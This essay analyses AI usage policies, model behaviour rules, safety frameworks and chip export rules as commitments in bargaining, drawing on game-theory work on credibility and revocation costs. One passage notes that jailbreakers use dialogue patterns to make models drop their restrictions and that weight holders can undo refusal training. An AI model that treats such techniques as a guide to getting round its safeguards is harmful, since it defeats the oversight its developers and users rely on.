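# Published AI policies as early commitments in bargaining: how to judge their credibility and how adversaries exploit them

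## How binding oneself in public can change a bargain

A published AI policy is a public statement, made in advance, of what a company or government will do about some use or property of artificial intelligence. AI companies publish lists of uses they forbid their customers, descriptions of how their models should behave, and plans for what they will do once a model becomes dangerously capable. The United States government publishes rules on which computer chips American firms may sell to China. People mostly read these documents as ethics, public relations or legal compliance, but they are also moves in a bargain, because someone on the other side wants what the policy withholds and reads the policy before deciding what to do next.

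Bargaining theory is a part of economics and of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another. In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step by which a party removes some of its own later options, or attaches a penalty to them, so that others expect it to act in a certain way. The commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that the party will keep it even when doing so hurts. Many announcements are not commitments in this sense, and the conditions that distinguish the two come from work on house sales, strikes and nuclear deterrence.

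### The house sale

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), examines the part of bargaining in which more for one party means less for the other. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know that there is a range of prices at which each would rather trade than walk away. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it, so logic alone can't determine the price. Schelling argued that tactics determine it, and in particular that a bargainer's hold over an opponent can come from "the power to bind oneself". If one party has visibly lost the ability to concede, the other must either concede or get nothing. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had seen this at work during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

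In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, since the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable and recorded bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Schelling never states what the seller could get elsewhere, but the argument only works if it is less than $16,000, so we assume $15,000 here.

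Before the bet, the buyer gains 20,000 − p from buying at price p, so he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. After the bet, any price above $16,000 also makes him forfeit $5,000, which leaves him with 20,000 − p − 5,000, a loss of more than $1,000. He would now rather have no house than pay $16,001. The seller can get only $15,000 from someone else, so she sells to him for $16,000. He gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit. He told her the truth about what he would pay, because the bet had changed his incentives.

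The forfeit has to be large enough to make the buyer's limit credible. With a forfeit of only $1,000, he would still gain from buying at any price below $19,000, and the seller could work that out. To credibly refuse to pay more than $16,000, he needs a forfeit of at least $4,000. The forfeit is the simplest case of a revocation cost, which is what a party loses by going back on a stated position.

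Schelling also found a weakness in this scheme. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer does not intend to do. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, leaving the third party with nothing. A sensible bettor would take the money, which reopens the whole range of prices. Betting with many people would make such a deal too expensive to arrange, and betting with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating might do the same. A reader judging a published policy can likewise ask who could release the author from it and whether the other side can influence that person.

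Bargainers can also bind themselves without a bet. A board can authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then not meet for months. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 can stir up their members until any leader who settled for much less than $2 would lose his job. A buyer with enough prestige at stake may need only to declare a position publicly, which is the closest of these devices to an AI company posting a policy on its website. Unlike a bet, though, a declaration is binding only if the public learns both the opening position and the final outcome.

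### Threats, promises and warnings

The house buyer fixes what he will do whatever the seller does. Most AI policies instead fix how the author will respond if a user does a certain thing or a model has a certain capability. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), distinguishes threats from warnings, which ordinary speech runs together. A threat is a declaration that one will respond to the other side's act by doing something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A warning points out a response that one would want to make anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, and one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

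A promise is a commitment to the other party, usually to do something that party wants and the maker may later be tempted not to do. Slantchev (2014) describes a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the other party acts against the maker's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if it acts in line with them. The recipient of a promise can waive it, but a threat would be worthless if its target could waive it.

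To be believed, a warning needs only evidence that the facts are as stated, but a threat needs more, because carrying it out after the act can no longer prevent the act and hurts both sides. In one of Schelling's games, the other player can go ahead with something the threatener dislikes. If the threatener lets it pass, the other player gets 2 and the threatener gets 1. If the threatener punishes, both get 0. Punishing leaves the threatener worse off by 1, so nobody should expect it, and the other player goes ahead. If both players can see that the threatener would face a penalty larger than 1 for backing down, punishing becomes the threatener's better choice. The other player then gets 0 for going ahead and 1 for complying, so they comply and the punishment never happens. This result doesn't depend on which player the punishment would hurt more, a point Schelling insisted on against other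 game theorists of his time, who thought a threat plausible only if it hurt the target more than the threatener.

Even without a bet or a court, the penalty for breaking a commitment can come from the relationship itself. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example in which two players meet twice. In the first meeting, each gets 30 if both are friendly, but a player who turns aggressive on a friendly partner gets 50. If they played this game only once, both would be aggressive and get 20 each. The second meeting is a different game, in which each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Both get 50 if they are friendly and 20 if they are aggressive. If both understand that a betrayal in the first meeting will lead to aggression in the second, neither betrays, because betrayal gains 20 now and loses 30 later. This fails if a player values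 later payoffs at less than two thirds of present ones. An AI company that expects to face the same customers and regulators for decades has a lot to lose by breaking its word, while one that expects the next two years to decide everything presumably has less.

### When moving first pays

In a leader–follower game, one side fixes its strategy first, and the other sees it and responds. Economists also call this a Stackelberg game, after von Stackelberg, who analysed two competing firms this way in 1934. Schelling described commitment as a kind of first move. The house sale can be shown in a table with two choices for each side. Gains are in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's listed first. The seller can still get $15,000 elsewhere.

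| | Seller holds out for $19,000 | Seller gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer holds out for $16,000** | 0, 0 (no sale) | 4, 1 (sale at $16,000) |
| **Buyer gives way** | 1, 4 (sale at $19,000) | 2.5, 2.5 (sale at $17,500) |

If the buyer and seller choose at the same moment, a sale at $16,000 and a sale at $19,000 are both stable, and the payoffs don't favour either one. If the buyer moves first and the seller sees his choice, he does better by holding out. She then gives way, because that gets her 1 rather than 0, and he gets 4. If he gave way instead, she would hold out, because that would get her 4 rather than 2.5, and he would get 1. The seller would also hold out if she could move first.

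If another bidder offers the seller $17,000, failing to agree with the first buyer is worth 2 to her instead of 0. Only the top left cell changes, to 0, 2. If the buyer binds himself to $16,000, she gets 1 by accepting and 2 by refusing, so she refuses and he gets nothing. The seller now does better by holding out whatever the buyer does, so the best he can do by moving first is to give way and take 1, which he would have got anyway.

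The seller's outside option, meaning what a party gets without an agreement, has changed. If the buyer had been free to choose any figure, he could have bound himself to a little over $17,000 and still done well, so his mistake was committing to the wrong figure. To avoid it, he needed to know about the other bidder. An organization that publishes an AI policy often has the same problem, because it can only guess at the alternatives of the party it is committing against.

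### What a commitment needs in order to work

Together, these examples show that a public commitment works only if the other side sees it, understands it and believes it. The other side must also not have bound itself already, and it must still be better off accepting than refusing.

Theorists have argued over how clearly the other side must observe a commitment for it to work. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in observing the leader's choice can eliminate the advantage of moving first. If the follower is certain what the leader will do, she dismisses any signal to the contrary as an error. The leader then has no reason to make a choice that is worthwhile only if the follower responds to it. The result covers only equilibria in which neither side randomises, and van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that in another equilibrium, which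 involves randomising, the leader's advantage approaches its full size as the noise shrinks.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute with students in Berlin, using twenty leaders and twenty followers in each version of the game. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of leaders who made the committing move rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. People with some practice can therefore tolerate a little noise. Publication removes most of the noise about what an AI company says, but it does much less to help a follower see whether the company's conduct matches its words.

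Getting the other side to understand a commitment is harder than it looks. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could tell afterwards whether a given allotment included a reward or a penalty. Schelling wrote that this scheme "suffered from implausibility". He concluded that a threat should depend on visible acts and leave as little as possible to judgment.

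Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, by contrast, favors stating general principles and relying on independent observers to interpret them. He argues that no finite number of words can capture exactly what one is asking for, and that a stark condition invites the other side to meet it in a way that does just as much harm. Whether vagueness or precision is more dangerous seems to depend on the adversary, since a precise line helps parties that want to stay clear of it as well as those that want to get around it.

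Whether a commitment is believed depends on the penalty for backing down and on any loopholes. A loophole that the threatened party can see weakens the threat before anyone uses it. This is a problem for any policy with an escape clause, which lets its author relax the policy under stated conditions. Big all-or-nothing responses are also hard to believe. Schelling observed that a donor who threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides so much, but that a small cut for each small misuse is easy to believe and the recipient soon learns from a few cuts. He advised against defining a transgression by one critical amount if the harm builds up in steps.

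A commitment that is sound in every other way can still fail because of its timing. If two parties bargaining by letter each sign a binding final offer before receiving the other's, and the offers are incompatible, the result is an impasse, in which they fail to agree even though some agreement would have left both better off. A person who expects a threat can also defeat it by committing first, but ignoring the threat after its maker is bound gives no such protection. For example, police officers who carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase write down the licence number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain by threatening them.

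The last item on the list, something better than refusal, depends on restraint as much as on the terms offered. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim of a threat has to know what the other side wants and may need assurance about what it does not want. Myerson turns this into a formula: the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the probability that it follows a provocation minus the probability that it comes anyway. If a rival expects a harm of 10 units with probability 0.9 when it provokes and 0.1 when it behaves, provocation raises its expected harm by 8. If it expects 0.9 in both cases, the threat deters nothing, however frightening it is. For example, a government's threat to tighten its export rules would not deter a buying country if the government tightened them every year no matter what that country did. Myerson adds that weak states tend to have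 trouble convincing others of their resolve, and strong ones of their restraint.

### The documents and who is on the other side

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its AI models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, applies to authorised resellers and to end users of products that integrate Claude. Some of its prohibitions cover all users and all uses, and uses with an elevated risk of harm must meet further requirements. Anthropic states that it will update the policy as the technology and the risks evolve, so it can release itself from its own commitments. The adversary may be a user who hides a forbidden purpose and never negotiates, or a large customer who wants a forbidden use and openly asks for different terms, as the US Department of Defense did of Anthropic.

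Rules for model behaviour cover what the model should refuse and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The company trains the model to follow the rules, so a user who meets a refusal has no employee to persuade. The adversary is the jailbreaker, who tries to get the model to break those rules. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes how certain patterns of dialogue get models to drop their restrictions, and notes that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can undo its refusal training. A company may therefore fail to keep a commitment it fully intends to keep, because other people can get the model to break the rules.

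Safety frameworks are companies' published plans for handling severe risks as their models grow more capable. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Most frameworks use thresholds, which are stated levels of capability at which a rule begins to apply. Karnofsky's primer describes the general form as a commitment that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or deployment if necessary. OpenAI, for instance, has committed not to deploy a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

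METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for revising the framework. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further than the voluntary frameworks by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

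In bargaining, the adversary of a safety framework is the rival developer, whose decisions a promise to pause might change. The safeguards are meant to stop jailbreakers and people who would steal model weights, but neither group bargains over a threshold. A rival developer can match the restraint or use the time to pull ahead. Karnofsky hoped rivals would match it, with companies competing to build the strongest protections.

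Export rules have legal force from the day they take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes them and sets limits on AI chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The adversary is the Chinese government, together with the firms that want the chips. They can buy chips below the limit, buy through intermediaries, or invest in their own chips. Each of these is an outside option of the kind that made the house buyer's bet fail. The American chipmaker has to obey the rule, but it has a strong commercial reason to design a product that falls just under the limit.

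## Working out which game a policy is part of

Companies and governments publish policies for many reasons, and only some involve a bargain. A rule about which tests engineers must run before a launch may change nobody's behaviour outside the company, in which case it hardly matters whether rivals believe it. Before judging how firmly a policy binds its author, a reader should check that another party has a choice that the policy could change.

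Four questions are enough to identify the game in most cases. Is there a joint gain to divide? Does the other side see the policy before it acts? Can the other side respond with a commitment of its own? Is the other side one identifiable party or a crowd?

### The four questions

*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005), a lecture on international relations, places conflicts on a line from pure cooperation, where the parties want the same thing and only have to coordinate, to pure conflict, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Bargaining lies in between: both sides prefer some agreement to none, but they want different terms. In the house sale, the joint gain was the $5,000 between the buyer's valuation and the seller's next best offer. An analyst can look for a joint gain behind an AI policy by trying to name a deal that both sides would prefer to no deal. There is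 probably such a deal between a company that wants revenue and a customer who wants a slightly wider licence, but there is none between a company and a person who wants help making a nerve agent.

Timing matters because a policy can only influence decisions that come after it. A secret rule deters nobody, and a rule that is published after a customer has built a product around the model comes too late to change the design.

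If the other side can't bind itself, the policy's author is the leader in a leader–follower game, and the other side picks its best reply. If the other side can bind itself, going first is less secure, because it may already have done so or may be about to. A government can bind itself by passing a law or fixing the terms of its contracts, but an anonymous user has no comparable option, because nobody would believe a vow from an account that its owner can replace in a minute.

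The last question is who the other side is. Slantchev notes that a negotiator must first identify the relevant actors. In talks over another country's emissions, those would be officials from the responsible agency and perhaps industry groups, but not the army. A crowd is harder to deal with because no member can accept terms for the rest, and one person's restraint achieves little if someone else goes ahead. Anthropic treats jailbreakers as a crowd. It pays anyone who finds a serious jailbreak, and it set a goal for its internal testing to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in that scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past safety goals, records this one as complete in October 2026.

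### Four kinds of game

The answers separate four situations that call for different standards of judgment.

In bargaining, an identifiable party sees the policy, wants something from its author and has something to offer in return. The policy works if it gets the author better terms without preventing a deal.

In deterrence, the author wants the other side to refrain from something and offers nothing in exchange, so the most the two can share is a wish to avoid the penalty. Deterrence needs no agreement, so it can work on a crowd. Each member weighs what the forbidden act would bring against the effort, the chance of failure and any punishment. A rule can therefore deter by making the act difficult as well as by punishing it afterwards.

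Developers racing one another could all gain from restraint, since each might prefer a world in which all take care to one in which none do. But no one developer can accept an offer on behalf of the others, and each may be tempted to press on while the others hold back. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A policy helps here only if some rivals make their own restraint depend on it.

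In internal planning, the readers who matter are the author's own staff. A safety framework can make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launch, even if no outsider believes it.

The table applies the questions to four policies.

| Policy | Joint gain to divide? | Seen in advance? | Can the other side commit? | One party or a crowd? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals aimed at jailbreakers | No, for the gravest uses | Yes, and anyone can test the model | No | A crowd | Deterrence |
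| Responsible scaling thresholds | Yes, if all rivals take care | The text, but only part of the conduct | Yes, with policies of their own | A few known rivals | Race among rivals, and internal planning |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes, a contract that both sides want | Yes | Yes, by fixing its own contract terms | One government department | Bargaining |
| US export rules on AI chips | Some, between the two governments | The text, but only part of the enforcement | Yes, with trade rules of its own | One government and many firms | Bargaining with the government, deterrence of firms |

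Which game the export rules are part of depends on whom one counts as the other side. Washington can bargain with the Chinese government, which can offer concessions and make threats. A trading firm that wants to smuggle chips through a third country can offer the American government nothing, and the rules affect it only through the chance of getting caught. An official who treated the two alike might soften the rules to win a concession from Beijing and inadvertently make smuggling easier, or tighten enforcement against smugglers and find that Beijing took it as a move in the trade talks.

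### One document, several audiences

Most AI policies have more than one audience. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it had hoped the original would push its own staff and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also expected that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments to act. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but that the consensus about risk it had hoped for mostly did not emerge. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

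These readers want different things from the text. Staff may work harder towards a target they could well miss. When Anthropic set its goal of outdoing the jailbreak hunters, it wrote that it had only "moderate confidence" of success. That is sensible for a work target but too uncertain for a promise that outsiders rely on. A rival that might slow down wants to know whether the author will too, but a rival with no such intention reads a promise to pause as a forecast of when it will face no competition.

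Regulators and customers want enough detail to check what the company does, but competitors and attackers can also read any detail it publishes. Anthropic therefore redacts the Risk Reports it publishes under the policy. Its stated reasons include protecting trade secrets and public safety. Anyone using the public version to check the company in good faith can't see the redacted passages either.

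An author can ease the conflict by writing a separate text for each audience. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has also moved many of its working targets into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, instead presents proposed principles for legislation alongside a list of the company's own voluntary actions. Combining them may make the proposals more persuasive to lawmakers, but it also shows rivals what Anthropic has already given up without getting anything in return.

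The four questions are worth asking separately for each audience, because the same clause can be a serious commitment to employees, who see whether managers keep it, and nearly worthless as a signal to a rival who can't see that.

### When outsiders see the text but not the conduct

The details of Bagwell's result about noisy signals help in judging any policy whose execution is partly hidden. In his example, two firms decide how much to produce. Turocy (2016) worked through it numerically in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, using the payoffs below, with the leader's payoff listed first.

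| | Follower holds back | Follower produces normally |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces normally** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same moment, the leader does better by producing normally whatever the follower does. He gets 6 rather than 5 if she holds back, and 4 rather than 3 if she produces normally. The follower can work this out, so she produces normally too and each gets 4. If the leader moves first in plain view, he produces a lot. The follower then holds back, because that gets her 2 rather than 1, and the leader gets 5, which is 1 more than he gets without a visible commitment.

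Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is right 99% of the time. If she were certain that he would produce a lot, she would ignore the signal, so he could produce the normal amount and get 6 instead of 5. Therefore, the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is the one where each gets 4.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, drew attention to a randomised equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99% of the time and normally 1% of the time. A signal of normal production is now equally likely to come from a real lapse or a faulty signal, so the follower can no longer dismiss it. She is indifferent between her two replies and produces normally after about 51% of such signals, just enough to cancel what the leader would gain by lapsing. He gets about 4.99 on average, nearly the full 5, and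 would still get about 4.88 with an error rate of 10%.

The advantage does disappear if the signal is unreliable enough. In Bagwell's example, committing lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does, and he gains 2 if she holds back instead of producing normally. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance that she holds back by at least one half. If the signal is right with probability p and she always trusts it, she holds back with probability p when he commits and 1 − p when he doesn't. The difference is 2p − 1, which reaches one half when p is three quarters. At that point his payoff is 4.5, and below it his payoff falls back to 4. The cut-off would differ with other payoffs, but Myerson's formula for threats similarly depends on the difference between two probabilities.

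The remaining question is which equilibrium people would actually reach. Van Damme and Hurkens gave theoretical grounds for expecting the one that favours the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that even with many players, at least one outcome of the game without noise usually survives when a little noise is added. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell’s Example*, found less support for the leader's advantage. They modelled populations of players who gradually drop strategies that do badly. In most of their models, play could settle on the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases it settled only there. In one class of models, it always did so once the population was larger than one divided by the error rate, or more than 100 players for a 1% error rate. The leader's advantage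 reliably returned only when players kept adjusting towards the best reply to what everyone was currently doing, which Oechssler and Schlag thought required unrealistically well-informed players.

The Berlin students in the experiment by Huck and Müller nevertheless learned to commit, apparently because followers took signals at face value. Followers who received a noisy signal that the leader had committed ignored it in only 16 of 212 decisions. In an extra session with a 10% error rate, nine of the eleven leaders committed in each of the last three rounds. I would give this more weight than the evolutionary models because it concerns real people. But after each round, every follower opened an envelope and found out what the leader had really done, an advantage that outsiders to an AI company usually lack.

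*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader takes the follower even a little time or money, the payoffs are the same as if she couldn't observe him at all. A follower who is sure what she will find has no reason to look, and if she won't look, the leader has no reason to commit. The result weakens if players can make mistakes, as real players do. Still, if a customer never reads a fifty-page policy because its lawyers assume they know what it says, the author has little reason to follow it.

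### What this means for a company's rules

The same payoffs could describe a company deciding whether to enforce a published rule. The company gets 6 if customers comply and it quietly saves the cost of enforcement, 5 if they comply and it enforces, 4 if they don't comply and it doesn't enforce, and 3 if it enforces and they break the rule anyway. Customers prefer to comply only if the company really enforces the rule. The signal is whatever they can learn about enforcement. If that signal is right less than three quarters of the time, the company gains nothing from customers by enforcing the rule, although it may have other reasons to enforce it.

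Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does a lot to make the company's conduct visible, but it gives employees a much clearer signal than it gives rivals. The company publishes every change to the policy and commits to issuing a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. But it requires a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. About once a year, a third party separately checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

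Some lapses come to light only because the company that wrote the policy reports them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several from the policy's first year. It completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so they could understate what it could do. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. An outsider could perhaps have noticed the late evaluations, but would have had little chance of spotting the weak tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, though a reader can't tell from the list how many other lapses there were.

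Sometimes a company can't tell whether the conditions in its own policy have been met. Anthropic said in 2026 that some models had approached its thresholds and that it couldn't determine whether they had crossed them. If the company doesn't know whether a condition applies, a rival can't check whether the company kept its word. Version 3.4 of its policy also contains promises that depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic concedes there that it will often lack the information to tell whether the relevant scenario applies.

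Visible acts are easier to judge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anyone can notice if Anthropic breaks that pause, because a generally released model has users. A rival would find it far harder to verify a pause in training or internal use.

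### When it pays not to know

In the games discussed so far, the party that moves first wants the other side to see its commitment, but the other side may have good reason not to look. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, published a model in June 2026 that allows for this. The model treats AI systems as the bargainers, so it applies to companies only by analogy.

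*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Before bargaining, each can commit to a way of deciding what to demand, open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing. The commitments can be conditional. For example, Alice might commit to demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. If they end up locked into incompatible demands, each falls back on its outside option, which may be conflict.

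Suppose Alice wants to make a sophisticated commitment of this kind but can't yet make it credible. In the meantime, Bob could commit to a high demand, which is worthwhile for him only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can show him that it won't by closing her channel until she is ready and letting him know that she has closed it.

The house sale shows why this can work. Suppose the seller plans to bind herself next week to a price of $17,500, which would give each side a gain of $2,500. If the buyer makes his bet today and she hears of it, she will drop her plan and sell for $16,000, as before. But if she has visibly arranged to receive no messages until she is bound, his bet would conflict with her fixed price and he would get nothing, so he does better not to bet. DiGiovanni notes the danger that the other party might try the same thing. If the buyer also makes himself unreachable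 and binds himself to $16,000, they cannot agree on a price and he does not get the house.

DiGiovanni assumes that the agents make only fully credible commitments, that they have no private information and that only two of them interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. None of these assumptions is true of AI companies, and they may be optimistic even for AI systems. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an earlier essay, argues that systems built by methods like today's could remain about as opaque to one another as human brains, which would limit their ability to verify each other's commitments.

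Companies would also struggle to close the channel. A developer that needs three months to write a usage policy is in something like Alice's position, since a large customer could announce its own terms in the meantime. The developer could declare that it won't consider outside demands until the policy is finished, but the customer would have good reason to doubt this, because the people writing the policy could still read about those terms in the news.

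## Measuring what it would cost to go back on a policy

Once a reader knows who the other side is, the next question is whether the policy's publisher would keep it despite a good reason to abandon it. Most policies are easy to keep on the day they come out but become harder to keep when a large customer wants a forbidden use or a rival releases a better model.

### The reversal test

A party will keep its policy if

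R > G

where G is what it would gain by reversing, before any penalty, and R is the revocation cost. The house buyer passed this test, because his $5,000 forfeit was larger than the $4,000 he could have gained by giving way. Both figures must describe the moment of temptation, not the day of publication.

Some costs arise only if outsiders find out about the reversal. If they find out with probability d, the party loses L when they do, and it loses S in any case, the test becomes

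S + dL > G.

Suppose a company's usage policy forbids a certain kind of surveillance, and a customer offers a contract worth $100 million in profit if the company will allow it. (These figures are invented.) If people learned of the reversal, the company would lose other customers worth $90 million and spend $40 million replacing staff who resigned. An open reversal would cost $130 million and gain $100 million, so the company keeps its rule. If it could make an exception quietly, with an even chance of discovery, the expected cost would be only $65 million and the exception would be profitable. It would stop being profitable once the chance of discovery passed 77% (100 divided by 130).

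If the contract were worth $150 million, the company would reverse its policy even if it had to do so publicly. The test therefore estimates how large an offer it would take to make the company reverse. A policy that would hold against an offer of $100 million may not hold against a larger one. The other side also has to believe the estimate. A customer who thinks the company would lose only $60 million by reversing will keep pressing, even if the true figure is $130 million.

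### When each further concession costs more

The reversal test treats backing down as all or nothing, but a party can also back down partway. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) models two bargainers who simultaneously demand shares of something and can later accept less, with a penalty for doing so. If their demands are incompatible, the model applies the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' payoffs. Each side's payoff is net of its penalty for backing down.

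The simplest version has linear costs. A bargainer who demanded a share z and accepts a smaller share x pays k(z − x), so k is the cost per unit conceded. Call the buyer's rate k₁ and the seller's k₂. Moving a small slice from the seller to the buyer raises his payoff at the rate 1 + k₁, since he gets the slice and also avoids the penalty for conceding it. It lowers hers at the rate 1 + k₂. The product stops rising when these rates, each divided by that side's payoff, are equal. If the buyer had demanded less than this, he could ask for slightly more and the seller would be the one to back down. The same goes for her. Only one pair of demands is therefore stable, and it gives the buyer the share

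(1 + k₁) / (2 + k₁ + k₂).

In the house sale, the two sides have $5,000 to divide. If the buyer's rate is 3 and the seller's is 1, he gets 4/6 of it, or about $3,333, and the price is about $16,667. If the seller raises her rate to 3 as well, each gets half and the price is $17,500. The buyer's commitment is still as costly to revoke, but it no longer gives him an advantage. Muthoo proves that, for a wider class of cost functions, a bargainer's share rises with their marginal cost of revoking, meaning the cost of conceding a little more.

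When an AI company breaks its own policy, the size of the penalty matters, but so does how it is spread across exceptions. If the first exception does all the damage to the company's reputation, the company has little reason to refuse a second. A company that lost some customers with every exception would have a reason to refuse each new one.

The exact share depends on what happens after the demands clash. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaced the Nash solution with a single round in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. With linear costs, this produces a range of stable outcomes. The buyer gets between 60% and 80% of the gain when his rate is 3 and the seller's is 1, and between 43% and 57% when both rates are 3. The side with the higher rate gets more in both this model and Muthoo's, so that result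 deserves more trust than any particular percentage.

Muthoo (2000) later argued in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that the tactic works best for someone who bargains on behalf of a constituency. A minority government in a strong democracy would suffer badly for breaking a promise to voters, so it can expect good terms from an unelected government that would hardly suffer. He also warned that bargaining may end in stalemate when both sides have high costs of backing down. That can't happen in his 1996 model, where each side knows the other's costs, but it can in an earlier model by Crawford, where those costs are uncertain.

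### Tying hands and sinking costs

Parties can raise the cost of reversal in advance, but not every expensive gesture does so. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders try to make their intentions believable. A leader who ties his hands incurs a cost only if he fails to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard his pledge. This is an audience cost, the part of the revocation cost that observers impose. A leader who sinks costs spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it by changing his mind.

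Tying hands adds to R, but sinking costs does not, because the money is gone whether or not the party keeps its word. A sunk cost can only serve as evidence of sincerity, and only if an insincere party would have been unwilling to pay it.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who stands firm never incurs the audience cost, but if the other side stands firm too, he can no longer back down without incurring it. The model also implies that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though Fearon admitted that real leaders sometimes do. A company likewise may not mean to keep a promise, even if breaking it would be embarrassing.

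*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to the much harder problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use greatly superior AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs are a poor signal here, because a government that secretly plans to break its word has more to gain from being trusted than an honest one does.

Spending on safety can also mislead customers about which companies will keep their promises. Suppose that a reputation for safety would bring either of two companies $30 million in new business, and that the dishonest one also plans to make $100 million later by breaking its promises. If customers trust only companies that spend $40 million on safety research, the honest company will decline and the dishonest one will pay. The spending would be better evidence of honesty if honest companies also valued the research for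 its own sake, as they may. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in costs that a party pays in instalments whatever it does.

A different problem with tied hands is that the gain from reversal can outgrow the penalty. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. A company that writes a policy when it is small faces milder versions of both problems, since the contracts it ruled out may become far more valuable and a new board may care less about the rule.

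Audiences may also be unwilling to punish a reversal. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Similarly, customers can punish a company by withdrawing their money, but many rules in a usage policy protect people who are not customers, such as the targets of surveillance.

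A more promising device is a cost that a party pays up front and recovers by behaving well. In Patell and Guest's example, a government places assets in escrow with a third party, which returns them only if the government keeps its commitment. In the surveillance example, a company facing an even chance of discovery would need to put more than $70 million in escrow, because half the sum of 130 and 70 is 100. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such arrangements have few precedents and that the sums might have to be enormous.

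### Taking the option away

A party can also make reversal impossible instead of disadvantageous. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A government might ensure that its AI systems lack a dangerous capability, or that they will refuse to use it even if their operator asks. A rival confident of this would not need to estimate R or G.

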